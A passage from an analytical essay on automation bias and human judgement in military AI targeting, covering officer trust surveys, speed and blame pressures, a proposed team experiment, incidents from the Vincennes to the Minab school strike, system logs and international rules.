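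Lushenko and the philosopher Rob Sparrow also wrote *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), which examines the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI. Describing the findings in a podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko said that cadets can learn to trust "minotaur warfare", in which a machine directs soldiers in combat, about as much as they already trust AI used for strategic decisions. To test that claim, researchers would need to compare cadets who had been trained to trust minotaur warfare with cadets who hadn't. Sparrow warned that people who grow up with a technology may become less critical of it than they should be.

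The surveyed cadets tolerated inaccurate systems, while West Point cadets in the aircraft experiment followed wrong advice less often than civilians. These findings are compatible, because a cadet can accept a high error rate in a hypothetical weapon and still reject a wrong answer about an aeroplane she can see. A commander would worry about cadets' credulity after reading only the survey, but would probably be reassured after reading only the experiment.

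### Why trust is a poor stand-in for reliance

Another of Lushenko's experiments at the two war colleges, reported in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023), measured trust and support separately. Four groups of officers read about AI that made either tactical or strategic decisions, overseen by either people or machines. A fifth, the baseline group, read a description without these details. Among officers who read about strategic decisions overseen by a machine, trust was 18.8 percent lower than in the baseline group and support was 18.3 percent lower.

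For minotaur warfare, however, officers' support exceeded their trust. *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"* (Kreps, George and Lushenko, 2023) had proposed that the American public's willingness to use AI similarly exceeds its trust in it. Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to endorse forms of warfare that their leaders favour. That is plausible, but an officer could also support a system she distrusts because she expects soldiers to check its output, or because she thinks the alternative is worse. The experiment measured officers' attitudes, so it doesn't show whether they would have relied on the system.

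The West Point experiment recorded both stated trust and behaviour, and controlled for stated trust when comparing cadets with civilians. Other studies give indirect reasons to doubt self-reports. The pathologists gave the AI's estimate more weight under the countdown, but their confidence barely changed. How responsible the students who inspected rectangles felt depended largely on their opinion of the system. Confidence and felt responsibility aren't the same as trust, but these results suggest that people have limited insight into how much a machine affects them.

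Questionnaires also record officers' general opinion of a system, but how much officers rely on it varies from case to case. An officer who rates the system 4 out of 5 may still reject its "launcher" label when the object looks to her like pipes.

The word "trust" also has more than one meaning. Adam Henschke, another philosopher on the podcast, has worked with an account of trust as an unquestioning attitude. An officer who expects the system to be right 95 percent of the time but still checks every label trusts it by Lushenko's definition but not by this one. If she only rates her trust in the system on a questionnaire, researchers can't tell which meaning she had in mind.

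A headquarters could use trust surveys to compare the accuracy officers want with how its system performs. One War College officer, for example, wanted more than 95 percent accuracy from strike systems without an accountable human. The headquarters could also repeat the survey after the system's accuracy fell. If stated trust hadn't changed, the users probably didn't know about the decline.

### Speed targets

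An officer may fail to check a label because her institution rewards something else. Pfaff observes that decision advantage means deciding both faster and better than an enemy, but that speed and quality often conflict and only speed is easy to measure. A commander who wants figures for a progress report will therefore tend to get figures about speed.

Defense One reports that Kahn and colleagues worry that shorter times between detecting a target and striking it might lead officers to delegate decisions to AI. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) lists organisational pressure, along with stress and uncertainty, among the things that make decisions less reliable. Neither claim is supported by measurements. The laboratory experiments measured the effect of deadlines and found mixed results, but they used a countdown on each image,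 which differs from an hourly quota.

A quota could discourage checking even if nobody orders analysts to stop. Suppose an analyst has to make 50 decisions an hour, which allows 72 seconds for each, and a second drone pass takes five minutes of her attention. If she asks for a second pass on two cases, she has 50 minutes left for the other 48, or about 62 seconds each. If she asks for one on five cases, the other 45 get about 47 seconds each. Each extra pass leaves her less time to notice which of the other cases are doubtful.

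### Demand for more targets

In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (March 2026), a former senior military official who helped deploy AI in combat settings described another pressure. He said that about two weeks into a conflict, forces have worked through their prepared target list, and commanders start demanding new targets and asking how fast staff can generate them. His account is evidence that this pressure exists, at least in his experience, but it doesn't measure how the pressure affects anyone's judgement.

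Such demand could cause harm even if analysts stayed as careful as ever. Suppose a detection model correctly labels 95 percent of launchers and wrongly labels 5 percent of lorries as launchers. Early in a war, staff use it in places where half of the vehicles are launchers, so a "launcher" label is right 95 percent of the time. Two weeks later, they search wider areas where only one vehicle in 20 is a launcher. Out of 2,000 vehicles, the model, with the same error rates, finds 95 of the 100 launchers and mislabels 95 of the 1,900 lorries, so a "launcher" label is right only half the time. An analyst who relied on the label as much as before would be badly calibrated.

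The article found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI affects its users. The former official said that, because deployment was urgent, monitoring may not have been put in place. He also guessed that companies have only one or two people on site, if any, to help users day to day. An Anthropic official said the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists. Without records of how often analysts check labels in the first week and the third, nobody can tell whether demand for targets changed their behaviour.

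### A superior's preference

Lushenko expects *social desirability bias*, the tendency to say or do what others approve of, to be strong in the armed forces, because leaders set the norms that subordinates follow. On the podcast he said that senior officers have been "enculturated" to support capabilities they don't trust. *Trust in AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly argues that trust depends on command structure and culture as well as the system's performance. Sparrow thinks airlines have handled automation well partly because they train people to consider that an instrument might be wrong.

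None of this work varied what a superior wanted and then recorded what subordinates did. Lushenko found only limited differences in trust between ranks and interpreted this as a sign of strong professional enculturation. But the sample was mostly mid-career and senior officers, so it was unlikely to show large differences between ranks even without strong enculturation.

A superior's preference can also distort a trust survey. Lushenko removed identifying details from his data, but officers might be less frank in a survey run by their own headquarters after they had heard the general praise the system.

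### Fear of blame

An officer who overrides a correct system may have to explain why a launcher escaped. If she follows a wrong one, she can say that she did what the system recommended. Suppose she cares only about avoiding blame, and let O be the blame for wrongly overriding and F the blame for wrongly following. Overriding carries less expected blame only when

probability that the system is wrong > O ÷ (O + F)

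If the analyst would be blamed equally for wrongly overriding the system and for wrongly accepting its label, she should override whenever she thinks the label is more likely wrong than right. If wrongly overriding brings ten times as much blame, she has to be 91 percent sure that the label is wrong. In the earlier example of the truck that seemed to be carrying irrigation pipes, she was 84 percent sure that the "launcher" label was wrong. Under these incentives she would approve the strike, even though she had judged the evidence correctly.

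This is a model, and the surveys provide little data to test it. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports experiments on how a system's autonomy affects the blame that Americans place on drone operators after a mistake kills civilians. Testing the model would instead require data on the blame that officers expect from their own chain of command.

Lushenko found that officers who favoured congressional approval for military AI trusted it more, by 0.14 on the 0 to 1 scale. He suggests that political approval might shield commanders from blame when things go wrong. However, the result was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and it compares officers who already held different opinions. It also concerns blame for using AI, not for refusing its advice.

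### Smaller staffs

The comparison between about 20 people using Maven and a cell of more than 2,000 doesn't show whether a doubt raised by one of them would reach the commander.

Language models may make a small staff's doubts harder to see. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who co-wrote a paper on how these models make people's thinking more alike, told Washington Technology that they remove signals about who wrote a text. A commander who reads three assessments in the same fluent style has fewer clues to which passages came from her most experienced analyst. The paper concerns users of language models in general, so applying it to small staffs is an inference.

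Lushenko described an Army War College class that split into three groups for a planning exercise. One group worked without AI, another used it to look for things they had missed, and the third used it from the start. He concluded that experience was important for recognising bad AI output. He based this on a joint discussion of the groups' feedback, so the comparison is closer to a teaching exercise than a measurement.

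### Deferring to a machine or obeying an order

Suppose a standing order requires analysts to confirm the software's label unless they can document a reason to reject it. An analyst confirms the label "launcher" on one clip, then confirms "lorry" when an examiner shows her a comparable clip with the label changed. By the counterfactual test, her answer depends on the software, but she may distrust it and be following the order.

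An analyst who trusts the label and one who obeys the order give the same answer in every trial, so the examiner can't separate the effects of the label and the order. Seeded errors don't help, because both analysts let them through. If the analyst believes the label too readily, the headquarters can train her, but if she saw the error and thought the order left her no choice, it needs to change the order.

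The examiner could test the same analyst under two different orders. However, an analyst alone at a test computer has no superior waiting for the target and no colleagues working faster than she is. An analyst may also pass on a doubtful label because she expects the intelligence officer to check it, while he assumes that she already has. Researchers would have to test whole teams to observe this.

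### A team experiment

A suitable team might have two analysts, an intelligence officer and a commander. Each team would use a closed copy of the same software and review the same 200 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. Researchers would then randomly assign the teams different orders. Half would have to make 50 decisions an hour per analyst, and the rest could take all day. Within each half, some teams could override recommendations freely, while others would need a written reason and a superior's approval. An extra set of teams would see the same vehicles without labels or a speed target.

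The table shows invented results for the share of wrong labels that teams approve:

| | Free to override | Overrides need a reason and approval |
|---|---|---|
| No speed target | 20% | 35% |
| 50 decisions an hour | 30% | 65% |

Suppose the teams without labels make the same mistakes on 10 percent of these vehicles. The labels alone then account for another 10 percentage points, which is the best estimate of deference to the machine. The override rule adds 15 points when there is no speed target, and the speed target adds 10 when analysts can override without writing reasons. Together they add 45 points, 20 more than their separate effects combined, perhaps because analysts don't have time to write the reasons. A headquarters with these results would do better to drop either the rule or the target than to send its analysts on a course about automation bias.

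Researchers would also count the correct labels that each team rejects.

After a random sample of decisions, the analysts would estimate the probability that the vehicle was a launcher, and their colleagues and superiors would never see these estimates. If an analyst entered 10 percent and the team approved the strike, she had spotted the problem but was overruled because of something in the team or its orders. An estimate of 95 percent would mean that she had missed the problem or believed the label. Even then, the orders might be the cause, because an analyst who expects to be unable to override has less reason to look closely. The random assignment would show how much the orders matter, and the private estimates would help explain why.

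The same design could test the other pressures. An officer playing the superior could praise the system to half the teams. To study blame, researchers could tell some teams that a review board will examine wrong overrides and others that it will examine wrong approvals. They could also remove an analyst from some teams while leaving the workload unchanged.

The main obstacle is the number of teams. The formula for seeded errors gives 135 errors in each condition to detect a rise from 20 to 35 percent. But errors reviewed by the same team aren't independent, so researchers have to multiply that number by

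1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of errors each team sees and ρ is the correlation between results from the same team. With 20 errors per team and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. Each condition then needs about 390 results, or 20 teams. The four conditions and the unlabelled group would require 100 teams, or 400 people. Lushenko reached nearly 500 cadets, but filling in a survey is much easier than spending a day in a simulated headquarters. Fewer teams would be needed if each worked under several orders on different days, though they might carry habits from one day to the next, as people did in the alien puzzle.

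Participants in such an experiment would also know that their promotion didn't depend on it. An army could study incentives closer to real ones when it was already planning to change a rule. If it planned to require written reasons for overrides, it could introduce the rule in randomly chosen units six months early and test whether they caught fewer seeded errors than units still under the old rule.

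## Evidence from operations, incidents and field exercises

Decisions in combat can kill people and end careers, pressures that a simulated headquarters lacks. But researchers do not randomly assign the conditions of a battle or plant known errors in it, so investigators have to reconstruct events from what the equipment recorded and what the people involved remember.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

The Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The findings of the official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, support only part of the claim, sometimes made, that the crew overrode a correct machine.

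The ship's combat system, Aegis, recorded its radar data and some of the operators' console actions on tape. According to the tapes, the airliner climbed steadily along a commercial air route and transmitted a civilian code. But one operator reported a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and as the aircraft came closer, crew members called out that it was descending. Captain Will Rogers, whose ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

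The crew contradicted the altitude data, but Aegis never advised Rogers that the aircraft was civilian. It displayed data and left people to interpret it, which makes it descriptive in Bode's terms. Because it made no recommendation that anyone could override, an examiner couldn't calculate an override rate or a switch fraction for that morning.

Even the mistaken code may have been a real signal from another aircraft. Fogarty's team thought the operator had probably left his equipment aimed at the airport, where a military plane could have answered it. Later analysts have suggested a similar explanation for the mistaken altitude. Aegis had reassigned the airliner's first track number to an American aircraft that was descending far away, so anyone who typed in the old number would have seen that aircraft's altitude instead. Fogarty's team put more weight on "scenario fulfillment", in which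 people under stress unconsciously distort data to fit what they expect.

A crew that distorts data needs training of the kind that TADMUS developed, but if the crew read the wrong record, the software needs to change. The tapes don't show what each person looked at, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right. Rogers had reasons for his decision, but he was acting on what others told him and couldn't easily check the most important reason, because the large screens in front of him didn't show altitude.

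### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Fifteen years later, during the Iraq War, the operators of a Patriot battery accepted the system's wrong classification of an aircraft. Patriot is an American air-defence system that classifies objects partly by how they fly. On 23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. According to the British board of inquiry, the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like Patriot's own. The operators, who had about a minute to decide, sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and fired.

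The query was a real check, because a reply would presumably have stopped the operators from firing. But a friendly aircraft with broken equipment doesn't reply, and neither does a missile. The board thought the Tornado's equipment had probably failed. The battery was also still waiting for the communications equipment that would have connected it to the wider air picture. The operators therefore had very little information they could have used to overturn the label, and the board criticised their training for not teaching them to recognise false alarms.

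On 2 April another battery killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, after the system misclassified his F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre reports that the officer in charge ordered the launchers made ready but never ordered them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. Someone who read only the log would find a human order just before the launch and might mistake it for approval of the target.

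The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operators had learned to trust the system's software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 2003 Iraq war, and the board estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. At that scale, even an error that occurs once in a million observations is likely to happen. But a single crew might accept every classification for weeks before one was wrong, and until then its record would look as good as that of a crew that checked.

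### Lavender

No record comparable to the Aegis tapes is public for Lavender, the Israeli system that marks people in Gaza as suspected militants. The best-known account comes from six unnamed intelligence officers who spoke to Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine. The Guardian also published their accounts, but The Washington Times (2024) noted that it had received the officers' accounts to Abraham before his article appeared. The two reports therefore don't independently confirm each other.

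According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the accounts, reports that intelligence staff knew the system was only 90 percent accurate, yet spent seconds on each target, mostly confirming that it was a man. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day and contributed nothing except "a stamp of approval" (UPI, 2024).

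If one in ten people on a list of 37,000 were listed by mistake, that would be 3,700 people. Confirming that a target is male catches only the cases in which the system has selected a woman, so it misses a man who shares a militant's name or now uses a militant's old phone. An officer can therefore make his own check, and be ready to refuse a target because of it, without testing for the system's most likely errors.

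The 20 seconds are also hard to interpret. Fifty targets at 20 seconds each take less than 17 minutes, so the number of targets alone may not have forced this officer to hurry. He may have had other work, or superiors who wanted the list finished; another officer described constant pressure from above. He also said he spent 20 seconds "at this stage", which does not show what happened to the target before or after it reached him.

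Nadav Shoshani, an Israeli military spokesman, said that the military's directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve it. The military also denies that Lavender's output is a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan similarly argue that using such tools is a very preliminary step, after which legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers examine the recommendations in a "target room".

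These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Shoshani described what the rules require, while the officers described what they did. Two people could have approved every target, as the rules require, each in seconds. Or an officer who barely looked at a name might not have known how carefully someone else examined it afterwards. To distinguish between these possibilities, outsiders would need to know how long each reviewer spent and how many names each stage removed. Without the second figure, they can't calculate an override rate from the 37,000, because they don't know how many of those people were approved as targets or attacked.

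The later RUSI article *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, whose writer had argued that the Gospel, which proposes buildings, played a limited part in targeting, acknowledges that the reports on Lavender challenged many assumptions. It also cautions that nobody can fully assess the claims unless Israel opens its systems to inspection. Another later article, +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, disputes the idea that the machine had taken over. Two of the officers said that in the early weeks they had permission to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant, a limit that a person chose. If the accounts are accurate, people made some of the most important judgements once, for thousands of strikes, and a study of how long officers spent on each name would miss them.

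### The report on a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran. The CNN report is based on four anonymous sources.

According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which summarises the CNN report, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot that spring. The chatbot combined this intelligence with public information and classified intercepts, and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more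 closely and found the mistake.

People caught the error, but nobody has publicly identified them, and Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that we don't know how the error came to light. The lesson depends on how they found it. If the officials were carrying out a check that always precedes a boarding, the procedure worked, although very late. But if one of them happened to have a doubt, another team might have boarded the ship.

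Keating calls the episode an apparent textbook example of automation bias, which is the most likely explanation, but the evidence for it is thin. CNN couldn't find out what the cargo was. If the manifest listed something ambiguous, such as a specialised pump, an analyst working alone might have made the same mistake. Summaries of the CNN report also disagree about who misidentified the cargo. Ynetnews attributes the error to the chatbot, while The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes it to the analyst. The analyst's own reading of the manifest, written down before the chatbot answered, would help settle whether this was automation bias, as would readings of the same manifest by other analysts working without a chatbot.

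Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see that source. The second use of AI probably added to the problem for everyone who received the report. Officers are used to trusting documents in the standard format, and because this one used it, they had no obvious reason to scrutinize it more than a report an analyst had written from the original intelligence.

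CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Several also thought that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without questioning them enough, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. The West Point experiment can't confirm this impression because it compared cadets with civilians of about their own age, not with older officers.

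This case also can't be used to estimate how often analysts pass on false AI output. A mistake that officials catch while aircraft are in the air is much more likely to reach a journalist than one that a colleague at the next desk corrects. Mistakes that nobody notices won't be reported at all.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon began a full investigation in March but had not published its report by October, when officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

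Several people described the investigation to the Los Angeles Times for *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school's site had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and American records still classified it as military. But satellite images show that walls had separated the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows play markings on the ground. Military Times notes that the school also had its own website.

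At least one American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the main target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that people reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. A test of individual judgement would have given the analyst full marks for judging independently and correctly, even though that judgement made no difference. Pfaff's approach, which assesses the whole network of people and software, would have been more likely to expose the fault.

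Years later, staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day. Gupta cites a former senior defence official who warned against concluding from this that Maven found the target, because the site had probably been on American target lists for years. It is also unclear whether the software ranked the site highly or people using it did.

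The most relevant evidence on human judgement is the officials' statement that some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be right, because Maven may have worked as Palantir intended while its users depended on a check that it didn't perform. The users would then have made an error of omission, treating the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound.

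Overreliance was one of several problems. Central Command hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the preparation that had once taken hours. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, which left Central Command's team with one person instead of ten. Nobody from such a team reviewed the site. Because these factors affected the same people at the same time, a single strike can't show how much each contributed, though interviews may reveal which of them mattered to a particular analyst.

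The error could also have happened without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for a Yugoslav military supply office. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the databases used to validate targets didn't contain the embassy's correct location, and that nobody in the review process caught the mistake. So an outdated database and hurried reviewers are enough to cause such a strike. To learn whether Maven made the strike more likely, investigators would need to compare how often staff caught outdated entries when they used the software and when they didn't.

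In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified the target's accuracy, according to Air Force Times. Neither question has a public answer. The Decoder reports that American doctrine includes an optional step, called target vetting, in which staff check the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command vetted this target. Investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, so they may know more than they have published. Confirming that a human reviewed the target would not establish what information the reviewer had, and a reviewer who checked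 it against the same database would have found that everything matched.

Palantir has since given Maven the ability to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag problems that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some anomalies. This could prevent another Minab, but the benefit depends on whether staff keep checking targets themselves. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed targets rest on outdated information, and staff working without the feature find 30 of them, leaving 20. If staff stop checking once the feature is added, 10 remain if the software finds 40, but 30 remain if it finds 20, which is worse than before. If the software finds 40 and staff still find the same share of the rest, four remain. To tell which of these situations it is in, a headquarters needs to measure both the share of outdated targets the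 software catches and the share of the rest that staff catch.

### The planning exercise at Nellis

Field exercises can produce cleaner numbers than combat, but those numbers are not always the relevant ones. In the exercise at Nellis Air Force Base, an AI system produced plans in under a minute, and 97 percent were viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. According to War on the Rocks, a viable plan was one that could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. One operator called the AI system's output an "80 percent solution". This is compatible with the 97 percent figure, because a plan can respect the fuel limits and still need an experienced planner to finish it.

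These results concern the speed and quality of planning, not the independence of planners' judgement. Planners who approved every machine plan unread would have ended up with 97 percent viable plans, compared with 100 percent for planners who found and repaired every bad one. That three-point difference would be easy to miss in a short exercise.

The 48 percent is an unaided baseline for making plans, which is a different task from assessing them, so it doesn't measure judgement either. A planner who can't produce a workable plan in 19 minutes may still see at once that a tanker in someone else's plan can't reach its refuelling point.

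The operators who caught flaws in some of the machine's plans showed some sign of independent judgement. To measure this, the organisers would have needed to count the flaws that operators missed as well as those they caught. They could also have closed a runway halfway through the exercise and recorded which operators abandoned the plans that depended on it.

In an exercise, an opposing team could also use decoys to make the system give wrong recommendations. War on the Rocks warns that an enemy can exploit officers' deference in the same way, by feeding the system decoy formations and false signals without touching the software. Operators might find the decoys harder to recognise as tests than labels an examiner had altered. The organisers would know where the decoys were, so they could score the answers.

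### What system logs could show

A system like Maven could in principle record how long people review each recommendation, which sources they open, how often they override the system and what reasons they give. Logging would take little extra time for officers and would cover decisions made under real pressure. But each of these measures can be misleading when used alone.

*Review time* is informative at the extremes. If an officer approved a target half a second after it appeared, she can't have examined it on that screen. But she may have studied the same target for an hour that morning, and a colleague whose log shows ten minutes may have been on the telephone. Averages are even less informative, because they hide how reviewers divide their time among targets. Suppose two analysts each review 50 targets in 1,000 seconds, an average of 20 seconds per target, which is the same as for the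 officer who described himself as a stamp of approval. One analyst spends exactly 20 seconds on each target. The other spends 5 seconds on each of 45 clear cases and 155 seconds on each of the five doubtful ones, and is probably using her judgement better.

An examiner should therefore check whether people spend longer on harder cases, and should rate difficulty without using the system's confidence score. A reviewer who slows down only when that score is low is still relying on the system to choose which cases get attention. Laboratory results on time limits are too mixed to support a single minimum review time for every case.

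*Sources opened* can show that someone looked beyond the recommendation, but not that they read or understood what they found. The number of sources is also a poor guide to independence. If three officers open three screens that draw on the same database, the log records three checks, but a single outdated entry can mislead all of them. The count would be useful only if the system recorded where each source came from and whether the recommendation had already used it. Some of the best checks might also be missing from the log. An analyst who found the Minab school's website on an ordinary computer would have left no trace in Maven unless she entered it there.

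The *override rate* seems easy to interpret when the system's error rate is known. If a system errs 2 percent of the time, a 2 percent override rate looks exactly right. But it is right only if the overrides fall on the errors. Suppose each of three analysts reviews 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and overrides 20 of them:

| | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Wrong recommendations approved |
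|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who checks well | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Analyst who overrides at random | usually 0 or 1 | usually 19 or 20 | usually 19 or 20 |
| Analyst who distrusts the wrong cases | 0 | 20 | 20 |

An override rate that stays the same when conditions worsen can be more revealing than one that changes. If a sandstorm raises the system's error rate from 2 to 10 percent and analysts still override only 2 percent of its recommendations, they must be approving at least four-fifths of the errors. An examiner with a good estimate of the error rate in each kind of weather can work this out without knowing which recommendations were wrong. If the override rate also rose to 10 percent, that wouldn't prove the analysts had overridden the erroneous ones.

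*Recorded reasons* come closest to what an examiner wants to know. The most useful ones cite a fact that wasn't in the recommendation and that someone else can check, such as "launch rails visible on the second drone pass". A reason like "consistent with intelligence" is less useful because it could accompany any approval. An analyst can also write a reason after deciding, or ask a language model to write it. Even sincere reasons can be wrong. Members of the Vincennes crew believed the aircraft was descending, and only the tapes showed that it wasn't. A log should therefore preserve what was on the screen at the time, including the date of every image, so that investigators can compare it with what people said they saw.

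Researchers also need information about outcomes to interpret logs, but it is easier to get for some decisions than for others. After a strike, analysts may learn whether they identified the target correctly. If an officer rejects a target, nobody attacks it, and often nobody finds out whether she was right. Researchers who had only strike records could therefore find some of the bad recommendations people approved, but would learn almost nothing about the good ones they refused.

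To correct for this, a separate team could review a sample of approvals and rejections, using evidence that the software hadn't selected. Suppose a unit approves 980 recommendations and rejects 20. The team examines all 20 rejections and 200 randomly chosen approvals. If it finds no errors among the 200, there could still be up to about 15 among the 980, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A larger sample would narrow the range but would take time that a headquarters at war may not have.

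Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved, according to Military Times. Current rules don't specifically require this. The Pentagon would also need a place to store the outcomes, but its inspector general reported in May 2026 that funding had ended for a platform that managed data on civilian harm.

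## Accountability, trust and professional norms in command

Logs and tests can help show whether an officer judged a target. An investigator also needs to know what the rules required of the officer. Several rules call for human judgement, but none defines a test for it.

### What the rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". It also requires the Pentagon to test the weapons realistically, but it sets no test for the people who use them.

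It is unclear how long this text will last. Human Rights Watch thought a Pentagon memo of January 2026 had removed the requirement. But in June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, which suggests it was still in force. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the requirement has long caused friction between fast procurement and legal review, and the update might relax it for lower-risk systems.

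The directive is also poorly suited to decision-support software. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials apply this definition to drones and overlook the software that directs them, and it proposes extending the definition to that software. Even then, a system like Maven would fall outside the definition as long as somebody had to press a button before each strike, so the change would not address officers who press the button without checking.

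American targeting doctrine deals with such software more directly. Bloomberg reviewed an April 2026 revision that the Pentagon hasn't released. According to Bloomberg's article, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine foresees systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply any. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary, adds that the doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human control. Neither account mentions a way to tell when reliance is excessive.

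The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers military AI in general, including decision support. The United States launched it in 2023, and dozens of other states have endorsed it. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and a state could meet the training provision by running a course without checking whether it worked.

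Under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. The group's *Rolling text* of December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for a human to assess legal obligations. It also said states should "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". An earlier version used "detect, correct or mitigate" in relation to bias, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. That change may have concerned only bias in data. But a duty to detect automation bias would have required some kind of measurement, whereas a state can claim to have prevented it without measuring it.

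The draft applies only to weapons that identify, select and engage targets without a person intervening in those tasks. It therefore does not cover a commander who approves each target, although automation bias mainly affects people who review a machine's recommendations.

The experts adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their chair told a meeting preparing for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the text still required human judgement and control. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, and that the text had lost important paragraphs. States also disagree about what the text requires. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said the references to human judgement create no new legal standard.

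The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the convention works by consensus. Stop Killer Robots had argued in *Box IV* (2026) for making the draft, including its section on automation bias, binding. A binding agreement based on the draft would still have left each state to decide how to assess its officers for that bias.

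### Why proportionality needs a person's assessment

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. It applies equally to strikes that software only recommends. Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Additional Protocol I of 1977 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to apply this rule. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but accepts the rule.

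Suppose software estimates that a strike on a launcher beside a warehouse would kill five workers. The commander first has to take feasible precautions, such as waiting until the workers go home or choosing a smaller bomb. If some harm remains likely, she has to decide whether it is excessive relative to the military advantage, and no fixed formula can settle that. A program that recommended every strike with fewer than ten expected deaths would recommend this one whether the launcher was about to fire on a town or was waiting for a spare part, though a commander could reasonably approve the strike in the first case and refuse it in the second.

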